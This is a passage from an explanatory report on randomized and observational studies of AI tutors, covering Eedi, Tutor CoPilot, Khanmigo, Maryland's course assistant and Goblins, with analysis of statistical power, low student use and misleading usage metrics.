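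- A chat with a supervised AI tutor that knew the question, the student's answer and the likely misconception.
- A chat with the same supervised AI tutor, which also had a summary of the student's history, such as past misconceptions.

The main outcome was the score on Star Maths, a standardized test that adjusts its difficulty to the student's answers. Because this outcome was named in advance, Eedi could not later promote whichever measure came out best.

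The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 students in 10 schools. They used the platform for one class period a week, about 30 to 35 minutes, with a teacher in the room. After answering a question wrong and getting some help, students with any kind of tutor got a similar follow-up question right 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 43% for students with static content.

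This advantage disappeared on Star Maths. Among the 916 students who took the test both before and after the ten weeks, those with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with static content. Those with a human tutor scored slightly lower than both.

In 2025, AI and human tutors practically tied on the measures closest to the tutoring, and the AI's lead was on the next topic. Their new tie on follow-up questions therefore gives little reason to think that the AI got worse or that the human tutors got better, though The 74 describes it as a shift from 2025.

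The flat Star Maths result is also imprecise. The difference between the two AI groups combined and the static group would have a margin of error of about ±0.12 SD if the 916 students were split among the four groups in the proportions Brazão planned and the first Star Maths test explained half of the variation in the second, as the plan assumed. Under these assumptions, the trial had roughly a 37% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.1 SD and an 80% chance of detecting one of about 0.17 SD. So the result probably rules out a gain of 0.2 SD but is compatible with one of 0.06 SD, Kraft's average for large education trials.

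Missing students make the results somewhat less certain. About 22% of the 1,179 students missed at least one of the two tests, and Eedi's launch post had counted 1,525 students in the trial. If discouraged students skipped the final test more often in one group than in another, that group's average would look better than it should.

The same caution applies to the trial's other findings. Giving the AI a student's history did not noticeably improve outcomes. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, thinks this is because the AI already had information about the misconception behind each wrong answer, which is plausible. Brazão's plan gave priority to this comparison, but even with all the planned students, the trial had only a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD. Companies often advertise personalization as the main advantage of AI tutors, but this kind had no large benefit in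 the trial.

Girls with a tutor tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls with static content, while boys with a tutor did worse, particularly those with human tutors. The researchers suggest that a conversation after every mistake may feel to some boys like a "signal of failure", and that text chat may favor confident readers and writers. They call the finding tentative. Comparing girls with boys splits the sample, which makes the estimates noisier. On the same assumptions as before, the effect of AI tutoring on girls would have to exceed its effect on boys by about 0.24 SD to stand out clearly from chance. The public registration doesn't mention a comparison by gender, so the difference is best treated as an idea to test in another trial.

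### Why the gain might not reach the test

The gap between the follow-up question and Star Maths has at least four possible explanations, and the available evidence bears on them unequally.

Tutoring takes time that students could spend on other questions. The 74 reports that students with human tutors probably scored lower because they covered less material in more depth. The follow-up score doesn't reflect this lost time, because it measures success per mistake. Suppose a student with static content makes six mistakes in a class period and gets 43% of the follow-up questions right, or about 2.6. A student who spends longer on each mistake in a chat might work through only four, and at 57% she gets about 2.3 right. At these success rates, tutoring loses its advantage if students work through about a quarter fewer mistakes. Counts of completed questions in each group would show whether that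 happened.

This would also explain why the static group was hard to beat. Its students were practicing, like the Turkish students with textbooks, and they also had recorded explanations. The trial measured what conversation added to these, minus the benefit of the practice it replaced.

A broad test like Star Maths might also miss narrow gains, because most of its questions have nothing to do with the mistakes a student discussed with a tutor. A standard conversion for right-or-wrong answers turns 57% against 43% into an effect of roughly 0.3 SD. If the effect on a broad test were two to four times smaller, in line with Kraft's gap between narrow and broad tests, it would be about 0.08 to 0.15 SD, which the trial would probably have missed.

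Narrow tests can show gains from AI tutors in the same kind of school. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes four-week trials in England in which teachers tested Medly, an AI tutoring platform, on science topics they had already taught. Students who revised with Medly improved on written answers about those topics. The trials lost students and had only a short follow-up, so they provide little evidence about broader or longer-lasting effects.

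However, Star Maths can detect gains from mathematics software. *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, by the UK's National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), used the test in a randomized trial of Maths-Whizz, an adaptive tutoring program without a chatbot. The trial covered 63 schools and 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5. Pupils in the Maths-Whizz groups made one extra month of progress. The Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned the evaluation, reports that they used the program for an average of 32 minutes a week. The Eedi students spent about as long on their platform each week.

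The comparison suggests that the size of the Eedi trial mattered. Eedi equates a 0.17 SD gain from its own platform with two months of progress, so one month is probably less than 0.1 SD. A trial with more than ten thousand pupils can detect an effect that small, but one with 916 probably can't. The programs are only roughly comparable, though, because the Maths-Whizz pupils were much younger, and younger children tend to make larger gains in a year.

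The trial may also have been too short. The 0.17 SD was the effect of Eedi's ordinary platform after one year, and Eedi reports 0.30 SD after two. The control schools in the two-year study carried on as usual, and most already had another mathematics platform. If gains build up at a steady rate, the whole platform would produce only about 0.04 SD in ten weeks. The static group in the AI trial also had the platform, so the tutoring had to produce a gain beyond that.

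Students also received little help in total. Over ten class periods, they spent between five and six hours on the platform, and only part of that time with a tutor. High-dosage human tutoring would provide at least 15 hours over the same ten weeks. Even large human tutoring programs have modest effects on standardized scores, so an effect near zero from a few hours of chat is unsurprising. *Bridging the Gap* describes Eedi's current trial, which runs for a full school year and again uses Star Maths as its main outcome.

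The remaining explanation is that students forgot what they had gained. The Middlebury students' gain shrank within a week, and some of the Eedi tutoring took place two months before the final test. The follow-up question can't show forgetting because it comes right after the chat. Brazão's plan included up to two eight-question quizzes on topics from the previous four weeks of lessons. If students gained on those quizzes but not on Star Maths, that would suggest they remembered what they learned but the standardized test was too broad to show it. If the gain had already disappeared by the time of the quizzes, forgetting or lost practice would be more likely.

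The tutoring seems most likely to have had a small effect on Star Maths, possibly zero, which the trial could not measure accurately. The result contradicts the expectation that a 14-point lead on follow-up questions would become a large gain in mathematics. It does not show that the tutoring was useless or give a reason to prefer human tutors to a supervised AI.

### Advice for the human tutor

Tutor CoPilot, an AI system from Stanford, appears as a button in a human tutor's chat window and is not visible to students. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press the button to see three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for new ones or choose another teaching strategy from a list. The suggestions imitate how experienced teachers reason about a student's error, which researchers recorded by asking teachers to think aloud.

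*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested the tool of the same name in a school district in the southern US with FEV Tutor, a company that tutors students by text chat. The students were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level in mathematics. During the seven-week trial, 388 of their tutors had Tutor CoPilot and 395 did not. The analysis covered 1,013 students and 4,136 sessions.

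The improvement was on exit tickets, short checks that students must pass at the end of a lesson before moving on. In its summary *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, reports that students passed 66% of the time when their tutor had Tutor CoPilot and 62% when the tutor did not. The gain was 9 percentage points for students of lower-rated tutors, which makes sense if the tool mostly supplies expertise that stronger tutors already have.

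These are intention-to-treat results, and the tutors did not use the tool much. They clicked on it a little over 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions, or about once per session, and some clicks only switched between strategies. Perhaps a few well-timed suggestions were enough, or perhaps tutors learned from them and used the same approach later without clicking. The tutors with Tutor CoPilot also had extra training in how to use it, but Wang and colleagues think this mattered little because all the tutors had already had similar training in responding to mistakes.

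Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to label the teaching strategies in more than 350,000 chat messages. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The trial therefore found improvements in both the tutors' teaching and their students' pass rate. That is better evidence than a good rating of the tutors' messages alone, though it doesn't prove that the extra questions caused the higher pass rate.

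The trial has no direct result for end-of-year test scores. Wang and colleagues had originally registered end-of-year scores on MAP, a standardized mathematics test, as their main outcome. But the platform gave students whichever tutor was free, so a student could have a tutor with Tutor CoPilot in one session and a tutor without it in the next. By the end of the year, the students could not be cleanly divided into those who had the tool and those who did not. Wang and colleagues say they turned to exit tickets for this reason. Randomizing tutors was a sensible way to measure single sessions, but a year-end comparison needs students to stay in one group, as they did in Eedi's 2026 trial.

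Wang and colleagues roughly estimate, in place of a measured effect, that a full year with Tutor CoPilot might raise MAP scores by 0.024 SD. They also found that each additional exit ticket a student completed was associated with a MAP score 0.02 SD higher. Together, these figures imply about 1.2 extra tickets a year, the number a 4-point gain would produce over 30 sessions.

The estimate assumes that the link between tickets and scores is causal. Students who complete more tickets may be stronger or attend more often, in which case the true effect could be smaller. It could be larger if passing tickets sooner lets students reach more new material. A trial to settle the question would need about 27,000 students in each group to detect an effect of 0.024 SD, without adjusting for earlier scores. At an estimated $20 per tutor per year, the tool could still be worth buying for an effect that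 small, but no school could confirm the effect from its own test results.

### Two findings that are easy to misread

Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month trial in high schools in which all students had the same AI tutor. One group got practice problems in a fixed order, while for the other the software picked each next problem to suit the student's progress. The second group scored about 0.15 SD higher on a final exam taken without AI. This gain is the effect of a better sequence of problems for students who already have an AI tutor, not the effect of having the tutor. The exam covered the course itself, so it was closer to what students had practiced than Star Maths was in Eedi's trial.

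In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* announced a study that found teaching mathematics with AI to be fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), in a British magazine for teachers, adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. Speed, accuracy and feedback quality are properties of the tutoring, at the same early point on the chain as the approval rate for LearnLM's messages. They do not establish that students learned less, which the word "effective" in the headlines could suggest.

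## Trials of giving students access to an AI tutor

In both Eedi trials, students got help automatically after a wrong answer. Schools that buy an AI tutor usually give students a button or link instead, which they can ignore. Trials of access reproduce these conditions by choosing at random who gets the tutor, then leaving its use to students and teachers. They estimate how much students gain when a school adopts the tutor, counting those who don't use it.

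### Khanmigo in remedial mathematics

Khan Academy is a nonprofit whose website offers practice exercises and videos. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, runs in a chat window beside the exercises and gives hints and questions instead of answers. *One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, tested the website and tutor together in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026.

Students in these schools who score below grade level attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades, and remedial students in those grades spent the sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which included mathematics software in 14 of the 18 schools.

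Over a school year, students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more on the standardized MAP test than students in the other grades. That matches Kraft's average for large education trials, but the margin of error is about ±0.07 SD, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to twice as large. The estimate was 0.02 SD for the first year and 0.08 SD for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

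MAP is also more closely tied to the program than a standardized test usually is, because Khan Academy used each student's MAP scores to choose exercises in the areas MAP covers. Oreopoulos and Low registered Tennessee's annual state test, which has no such link, as a second main outcome, but their August 2026 paper does not yet include those results.

### From everyone offered to everyone taking part

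The 0.08 SD for the second year is an intention-to-treat effect. It averages over every student in the chosen grades who had entered the remedial program, including those who had since left it. Students leave when their scores improve, and by the last term 40% of the students in the analysis no longer attended the sessions.

Dropping these students would spoil the comparison. If the program works, the students who respond best leave the sessions, and those who remain are the ones it helped least. Students in the comparison grades face the same cutoff without the program's help. When Oreopoulos and Low checked the effect of dropping the leavers, they found that among students still in the sessions, the Khanmigo group had started the term 0.09 SD behind the comparison group. In the full sample it had started 0.04 SD behind, which is compatible with chance.

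So the researchers kept everyone and rescaled the intention-to-treat effect to estimate the effect of a full year of participation. In the second year, students in the chosen grades had a place in the sessions for about 60% of their terms. If the program did nothing for students in the other terms, the average effect of 0.084 SD came entirely from that 60%, and a full year of participation had an effect of 0.084 / 0.6 = 0.14 SD.

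Rescaling adds no evidence, because it multiplies the estimate and its uncertainty by the same factor. The plausible range for the rescaled estimate runs from almost nothing to about 0.28 SD. The estimate is also too high if students kept benefiting after they left.

"Participation" here means having a place in the remedial sessions, not talking to the tutor. The trial can't isolate the effect of talking to the tutor, because students in the grades chosen by lottery also got about 30 more minutes a week on Khan Academy and exercises matched to their level. Dividing the yearly effect by the average number of chats gives 0.04 SD for each weekly chat, which would imply an effect of 0.2 SD for five chats a week. Oreopoulos and Low calculate the figure but warn against believing it, since it is probably the effect of the practice divided by a small number of chats.

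### What students did with the tutor

To judge how much the tutor contributed, Oreopoulos and Low compared their result with a study by Eames and colleagues of Khan Academy classrooms without Khanmigo. That study estimated that students gained 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice in a year, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. In Tennessee, the gain per hour was 0.0072 SD, so practice alone could account for all of it.

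The tutor may still have made a small contribution. The Tennessee figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.015 SD. Eames and colleagues found lower returns for weaker students, so 0.0072 SD is a fairly good result for a remedial class.

The message records are a better reason to think the tutor contributed little. They cover 563 students in the second year. Nearly all of them (96%) tried the chat at some point, but the typical student wrote to the tutor on about one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where she got something wrong.

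Of all the messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, 13% were messages like "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9% were off-topic. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. That is about 24 messages per student over a school year in which the average student practiced on 45 days. The bare answers are hard to interpret because a number may have been a complete answer to Khanmigo's question.

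Students had few practical obstacles to using the tutor, which was on screen during compulsory sessions with a teacher in the room. In late January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open by default, so students no longer had to click to open it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Chalkbeat, an education news site, quotes Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, as saying that the findings highlight "how much motivation matters". Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* describes practice as more important than any single feature, including AI.

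A district could still reasonably buy the program, though it would mostly be paying for well-organized practice. The program costs about $15 per student per year on top of sessions that the schools already staff, and a gain of 0.06 SD would be cheap at that price.

### Lower grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland built an AI tutor, the Virtual Study Assistant, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It answers students' questions using materials that their instructor selects from the online course system. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a study of the tutor before offering it to all 40,000 students. Rice is also one of the study's authors.

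Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe the trial in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The trial ran in the fall of 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly gave some of them the assistant for their classes. According to Barshay, 15 of the 30 instructors got it.

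In the groups whose instructors taught the same course, students with access earned grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all courses the loss was 0.29 SD, not significant at the 5% level. Participation in the online course system, measured by discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college.

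These effects are very large given how few students used the assistant. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, quotes the paper's own figures: only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant even once, and about 40% of those had a single session. Bartanen argues that a treatment used so little should have had almost no effect.

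If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, the average user must have lost 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 SD, by the same division as for the Tennessee trial. That is more than Bloom's tutored students gained over three weeks. The same calculation for participation gives a fall of 6 SD per user. A few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly have effects that large. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also reports that the findings held for students who had access but did not use the assistant. So either something other than use of the assistant lowered the grades, or the two groups of classes differed for reasons unrelated to it.

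### What could have lowered the grades

Liu and colleagues suggest that an AI tutor can reduce students' involvement in the rest of a course. In surveys, students who used the tutor were more likely than nonusers in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, concluded that the tutor "may displace" engagement, which the newer version changes to "may reduce". The newer wording is safer because a tutor can't displace much coursework for students who never use it.

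The paper also tells readers, in a passage that Bartanen quotes, to take the wider AI environment into account. Maryland students could use ChatGPT and similar tools whether or not their instructor had the assistant. An official AI tool on the course page might have made students feel freer to use the others, which could harm even students who never opened the official one. Testing this would require data on students' private AI use in both groups.

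Another possible explanation is that instructors with the assistant set fewer online activities than before. Recorded participation depends on how much an instructor puts online, so a class with ten online quizzes will show more of it than a class with two, however diligent the students are. Setting fewer activities would lower participation for everyone in a class, including the students who ignored the assistant. Comparing the number of activities each instructor set in that semester and the one before would largely show whether this happened.

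Course grades have a similar weakness. They combine exams with homework and other work that students may do with AI, and the instructors who assign them know whether their class has the assistant. Some courses also count online participation toward the grade, and in those courses the two outcomes partly measure the same thing. A common final exam, taken without AI and graded by people who don't know which class each student was in, would come much closer to measuring what students can do unaided.

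Chance is a more plausible explanation than it would seem from a sample of 2,379 students, because the lottery assigned 30 instructors, not individual students. Suppose that differences between instructors of the same course, such as strict or generous marking, account for a tenth of the variation in grades. With 15 instructors on each side, the margin of error would then be about ±0.24 SD, compared with about ±0.08 SD if the researchers had randomized the same students individually. If those differences accounted for a fifth of the variation, the margin would be about ±0.33 SD. The estimate of 0.37 SD comes from fewer than 30 instructors, which would widen the margin further, because it leaves out the groups whose courses were similar but not the same. Adjusting for students' earlier grades would help, but it can't remove differences in how instructors mark.

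The trial provides even less evidence about tutoring in the stricter sense. The assistant answered questions directly unless an instructor switched it to a mode that guided students toward the answer, and Bartanen notes that only two instructors had it in that mode at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or test preparation.

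Rice told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, "We don't have clear findings from the study," and the wider rollout is on hold. The University of Maryland tells instructors that access alone is not an instructional intervention, which would explain an effect of zero but not a loss. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* compared a tutor that also drew on supplied documents with conventional instruction in an introductory marketing course, and found no significant difference in students' performance or interest in the course.

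### Adding people to an AI reading program

For *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two trials of an AI platform that teaches reading to elementary school children. All of the children had the platform and were supposed to use it for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to work either alone or in a small group with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were staff at five after-school programs in the first district and middle school students in the second.

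Among children working alone, 39% in the first district and 47% in the second never used the platform. Average use was about 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second, while the provider says benefits typically begin at 30. Children generally used the platform for a reasonable time in a few weeks and not at all in the rest. In the second district, children working alone averaged about 26 minutes in the weeks when they used it, but they used it in only about four weeks.

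Human helpers raised weekly use by about 1 minute in the first district and 4.4 minutes in the second, even though they spent about half of each session on conversation, which left only 15 minutes for the platform. Children with helpers also read 71% more stories in the first district and 80% more in the second. These percentages are large because the starting point was low. In the first district, the increase was from 0.28 stories a week to 0.48.

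Helpers did not make children more likely to use the platform at least once, and use varied more between schools than between the groups. In one school in the second district, children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week, and in the other they averaged 3. Whether a child used the platform at all probably depended mostly on whether the school held the sessions, which a helper could do little about.

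At the end of the year, the children with helpers had slightly lower reading scores in both districts, but the differences were well within chance. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports a similar general finding that human oversight helps engagement but not achievement.

These two trials had little chance of detecting an effect from the helpers. In the second district, helpers added about 98 minutes on the platform over the whole study. If an hour on the platform raised scores as much as an hour on Khan Academy did in Tennessee, that would raise scores by about 0.01 SD, far less than the margin of error on reading scores in that district, about ±0.28 SD. In the first district, helpers added only 22 minutes. And since every child had the platform, the trials can't show whether the AI taught anyone to read.

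### Reading a null result

When a trial of access finds no effect, several quite different situations could be responsible. A simple formula separates them:

effect of offering the tutor = share of students who use it × (what users learn from it − what they would have learned from the activity it replaced)

Offering students an AI tutor can have an effect at or near zero for different reasons, and a school needs to know which one applies because they call for different decisions. If 5% of students use the tutor and learn 0.30 SD more than they would from their usual work, the average effect of offering it is 0.015 SD, which almost no trial could distinguish from zero. If 80% use it and learn nothing, in time they would otherwise have wasted, the effect is zero. It is also zero if 80% use it and learn 0.20 SD, but would have learned as much from the worksheets it replaced.

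| Why offering the tutor had no effect | Extra data that would show it | What a school might do |
|---|---|---|
| Few students used it | Minutes and messages for each student, and a record of which sessions took place | Change how students meet the tutor before judging it |
| Students used it and learned little | An unaided test soon after real tutoring conversations, with a randomly chosen group that had no conversation | Replace the tutor or drop it |
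| It replaced something equally good | A record of what the comparison group did with the same time, and how much | Choose the cheaper option, or use the tutor where students have nothing comparable |

The Tennessee trial has unusually good data on use and some data on what the tutor replaced. Attendance at the remedial sessions was 94% in both groups, so Khan Academy replaced other remedial work rather than adding to it. In 14 of the 18 schools, that work included other software at least some of the time. The gain of 0.06 SD was measured against the other remedial work, so the gain over no help at all could be larger. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off, so Oreopoulos and Low had to take a comparison from another study.

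A record of what the comparison group did in the Maryland trial would have to include its use of other chatbots. Even without the problems with grades, the trial could only show the effect of giving one more AI assistant to students who already have several. That is useful to a university deciding whether to deploy its own assistant, but it would not show whether students learn more with AI than without it.

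### Does low use explain the small effects?

These trials point most strongly to low use as the explanation, and the problem is not unique to chatbots. Barshay describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as its makers recommend. Some tools do better on a modest target. Half of the students using Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor in Arizona, solved at least two problems a week, but only 6% used it for at least half an hour a week.

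Low use makes a small effect unsurprising, but it doesn't show that the effect would grow if students used the tutor more. The students who ignore a tutor may be those who would gain least from it, because they are tired, lost or uninterested, and a student who has to chat may reply "idk" until the session ends. Developers can also cite low use to excuse any disappointing result, without any evidence that the tutor teaches.

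If low use is the main problem, getting students to use the tutor more should improve what they can do without it. There is little evidence for this so far. In Eedi's 2026 trial, automatic help produced no detectable gain on Star Maths, though after only a few hours of use. Oreopoulos and Low describe a smaller experiment in the same Tennessee district that randomized both access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. The help improved accuracy on the next question. On a short test a week later, the estimated effects were positive but too small and imprecise to be conclusive.

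A trial could measure the tutor's contribution directly by giving one group the platform with the tutor and another the platform without it. If the tutor added 0.03 SD, roughly the gap between the Tennessee result and Eames and colleagues' average over a year's practice, the trial would need about 17,000 students in each group, before adjusting for earlier scores. A short unaided test after each tutored topic would need far fewer students, but it would not show whether the gain lasts or carries over to a standardized test.

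## Usage records: minutes, messages and completed problems

Few schools or developers will ever run a trial with 17,000 students in each group, but they do have the records that a tutor keeps automatically, such as how long each student was logged in, what they typed and which problems they finished. These records cover every user and cost almost nothing, so companies and school districts rely heavily on them. However, each figure shows learning only if a further assumption is true.

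| Figure | What the software records | What would have to be true for it to show learning |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Time logged in or active | She spent the time on problems she could not already do |
| Messages | How often she wrote to the tutor | Her messages contained her own reasoning |
| Problems finished | Correct final answers | She found the answers herself, without copying or guessing |
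| Skills mastered | A short run of correct answers | She can still answer such questions weeks later without help |
| Time saved | A faster finish | The saved time came from waiting or searching and not from practice |

Platforms define mastery loosely, although it sounds the most like learning of these measures. On Khan Academy, a student becomes "proficient" in a skill by getting every question in an exercise right, and an exercise typically has four or seven questions. She reaches "mastered" by getting the skill right again on a unit test (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026, *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*). ASSISTments, an older mathematics platform, lets students move on after three correct answers in a row, according to *The impacts of learning analytics and A/B testing research*.

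Students can produce short runs like these by luck if they keep trying. A student who gets 70% of questions on a skill right has a 24% chance of a perfect score on one four-question exercise, but a 75% chance of at least one perfect score in five such exercises. Under the three-in-a-row rule, a student who gets half the questions right will pass after 14 problems on average. A count of mastered skills therefore partly measures persistence. Khan Academy's "mastered" level is harder to reach by luck because it requires another correct answer on a later test.

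Message counts can move in the opposite direction from measures of student thinking. Udeshi and colleagues, who work at Khan Academy, test changes to Khanmigo by randomly assigning conversations to different versions of the tutor. An LLM judge scores how actively students are thinking from their messages. In one test, the researchers cut back the guidance that a math-checking program passed to the tutor. Khanmigo gave away the final answer 85% less often, and students sent about 8% more messages per conversation, but their active thinking score fell by 18%. The researchers think students were asking for the answer more often. In another test, a newer model for checking the math raised the score by 19%, while messages fell by about 4%.

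Students also send more messages when replies come faster. Cutting Khanmigo's response time by a third raised messages per conversation by about 5%. Northcutt and colleagues found in their GRE study that faster replies were associated with more practice and larger gains, so speed may well be worthwhile. But length alone doesn't show that a conversation was better.

### Two problems a week in Arizona

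Deer Valley, a school district near Phoenix, gave the AI tutor Goblins to about 6,000 middle school students in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and the tutor helped students by text, by voice and by drawing on a virtual whiteboard. Accelerate, a nonprofit that commissions research on educational tools, paid for an independent study of the results.

Barshay reports that the half of students who solved at least two Goblins problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end standardized test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate equates this with about three extra months of learning, but Eedi equated a larger gain from its own platform with two months.

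No one randomly assigned students to use Goblins. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes the studies Accelerate funded as quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers compare users of a tool with similar students who did not use it. Students with the same earlier scores and backgrounds can still differ in how hard they work. Use also depended on the teacher, since the district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students, but some assigned it to whole classes and others skipped it.

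The company Goblins says the study compares users with classmates who have the same teachers. That would be an improvement because it would remove differences between teachers, but it would not explain why one student solved 60 problems and a classmate solved 10.

The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. Goblins says that ten problems take roughly 15 minutes, so 50 problems over a school year take about 75 minutes. If that practice caused a gain of 0.11 SD, students gained about 0.09 SD per hour on Goblins, nearly twenty times the 0.0047 SD per hour that Eames and colleagues estimated for Khan Academy. The comparison is a little unfair, because many students in the Goblins group solved far more than 50 problems. But even if they averaged 200, their gain per hour would be almost five times the Khan Academy estimate.

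The company's own analysis of the district's test scores has the same problem. Goblins reports that students who solved one or two problems a week gained about three extra months of learning, and students who solved ten gained more than six. Two or three minutes of work a week probably doesn't produce a three-month gain. More likely, students who do any of the assigned problems, or whose teachers make sure they do, were already going to have a better year. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial, which could show whether the program caused the gains.

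### How heavy use can look like learning

Dosage studies risk selection bias, which can make a tutor that does nothing appear to help. For example, 200 students might use the same tutor. The 100 who are motivated solve 60 problems each and gain 10 points on a test, while the other 100 solve 20 problems each and gain 4 points. Both groups would have gained just as much without the tutor, and the motivated students gain more because they also listen in class and do their homework.

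An analyst who sees only the usage records and scores will find that heavy users gained 6 points more than light users. She can divide those 6 points by the 40 extra problems and report that every ten problems add 1.5 points. But if the school then requires everyone to solve 60 problems, the less motivated students will still gain 4 points.

A randomized trial avoids this error. If the school had offered the tutor to a random half of the 200 students, both halves would have had about the same number of motivated students, and both would have gained about 7 points on average.

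On Khan Academy's platform, Udeshi and colleagues saw their main quality measures improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas, although the tutor itself was no better. They attribute this to a change in who was using the platform, since teachers require students to use it during term but only keen students log in during the holidays.

Researchers usually account for differences in motivation by comparing students who started with the same scores, but this helps only as far as earlier scores reflect motivation. Yamkovenko writes in *Khan Academy Improves State Test Scores* that heavy users are typically high performers and that comparing them with others is not enough. Khan Academy's researchers have tried to improve on such comparisons.

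Khan Academy found that students who brought a larger proportion of the skills they worked on to the proficient or mastered level scored higher on MAP Growth, the standardized test in the Tennessee trial. This correlation held regardless of how many skills students worked on or how long they spent. It would also hold if the platform taught nothing, because students who already know the mathematics get perfect scores on the exercises and do well on MAP.

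A more informative analysis, which Khan Academy calls "You vs. You", follows the same students from one year to the next. A student's general ability and home circumstances mostly stay the same, so they can't explain why she gained more in one year than in another. In a summary of its studies, Khan Academy reports that students who increased their use by 30 minutes a week, or by 60 skills a year, improved their yearly gains on MAP by 0.09 to 0.18 SD. Over a 36-week school year, that is 0.005 to 0.01 SD per extra hour. But a student may practice more this year because she has a better teacher or has started to enjoy mathematics, and either could raise her score even without the extra practice.

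Eames and colleagues' *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026) uses differences in platform use between classrooms. Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* explains that when a student moves from a classroom that uses the platform little to one that uses it a lot, her scores improve. Her own motivation is a much less likely explanation here, because the amount of practice depends mostly on the class. The new teacher could still be better in other ways, though Khan Academy considers this unlikely after several checks. The result of about 0.005 SD per hour is close to the lower end of the year-to-year estimates, which makes both more believable. The effect is also small, since a student would need roughly 20 hours of practice to gain 0.1 SD.

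### The five-percent problem

Most students never get near 20 hours. Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* looked at the footnotes of studies by makers of mathematics software. In a study of 99 school districts, the 4.7% of students who used Khan Academy for the recommended 30 minutes or more a week gained 0.26 SD. Studies of DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL found gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD among students who used the programs as recommended, who were a similarly small share.

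If 4.7% of students gain 0.26 SD and the rest gain nothing, the average gain across a district is 0.012 SD. The software's average effect could be even smaller, because heavy users may be unusual students and the software may not have caused their whole gain. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of the Zearn platform were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas, though the Khan Academy study found no such pattern. The Harvard study of DreamBox found that differences in use came more from teachers and schools than from students' preferences, so heavy use may also be a sign of a well-organized school.

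AI has not obviously solved the problem of low usage. Susanna Loeb of Stanford, quoted in Stanford SCALE's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, describes researchers' "biggest finding" on AI tutors as very low take-up. The share of students who reach half an hour a week is 6% for Goblins and 4.7% for Khan Academy. Goblins advertises about twelve times the reach of Khan Academy, based on the 55% of Deer Valley students who reached the usage level linked to large gains. That level is a couple of problems a week for Goblins but half an hour a week for Khan Academy.

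A low threshold isn't necessarily wrong. Barshay points out that ASSISTments had strong results with small amounts of teacher-assigned practice. A company should still choose the threshold before it sees the test scores, because otherwise it can try several and publish the most flattering one.

### Finished problems without learning

Long before chatbots existed, students learned to get through tutoring software without thinking. Researchers call this gaming the system. A student might click each multiple-choice option until one turns green, or skip to the last hint because it contains the answer. Education Next describes a seventh grader who clicked every answer on an algebra question. When a researcher asked whether she knew what the question meant, she said, "Umm, not really." The software could still have recorded the problem as completed.

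Students can also get through a program faster without learning more. *The Uncertain Role of Educational Software in Remediating Student Learning* compared two versions of an online mathematics program in three school systems. Students with the modified version completed its objectives faster but did no better on the program's own quizzes.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee. Students with an AI tutor attempted fewer questions than students using the same software without AI, but they answered a larger share of them correctly. A company would have judged the AI a failure by the number of problems attempted and a success by accuracy alone. On a test a week later, the students with AI did slightly better, but the difference was only marginally significant.

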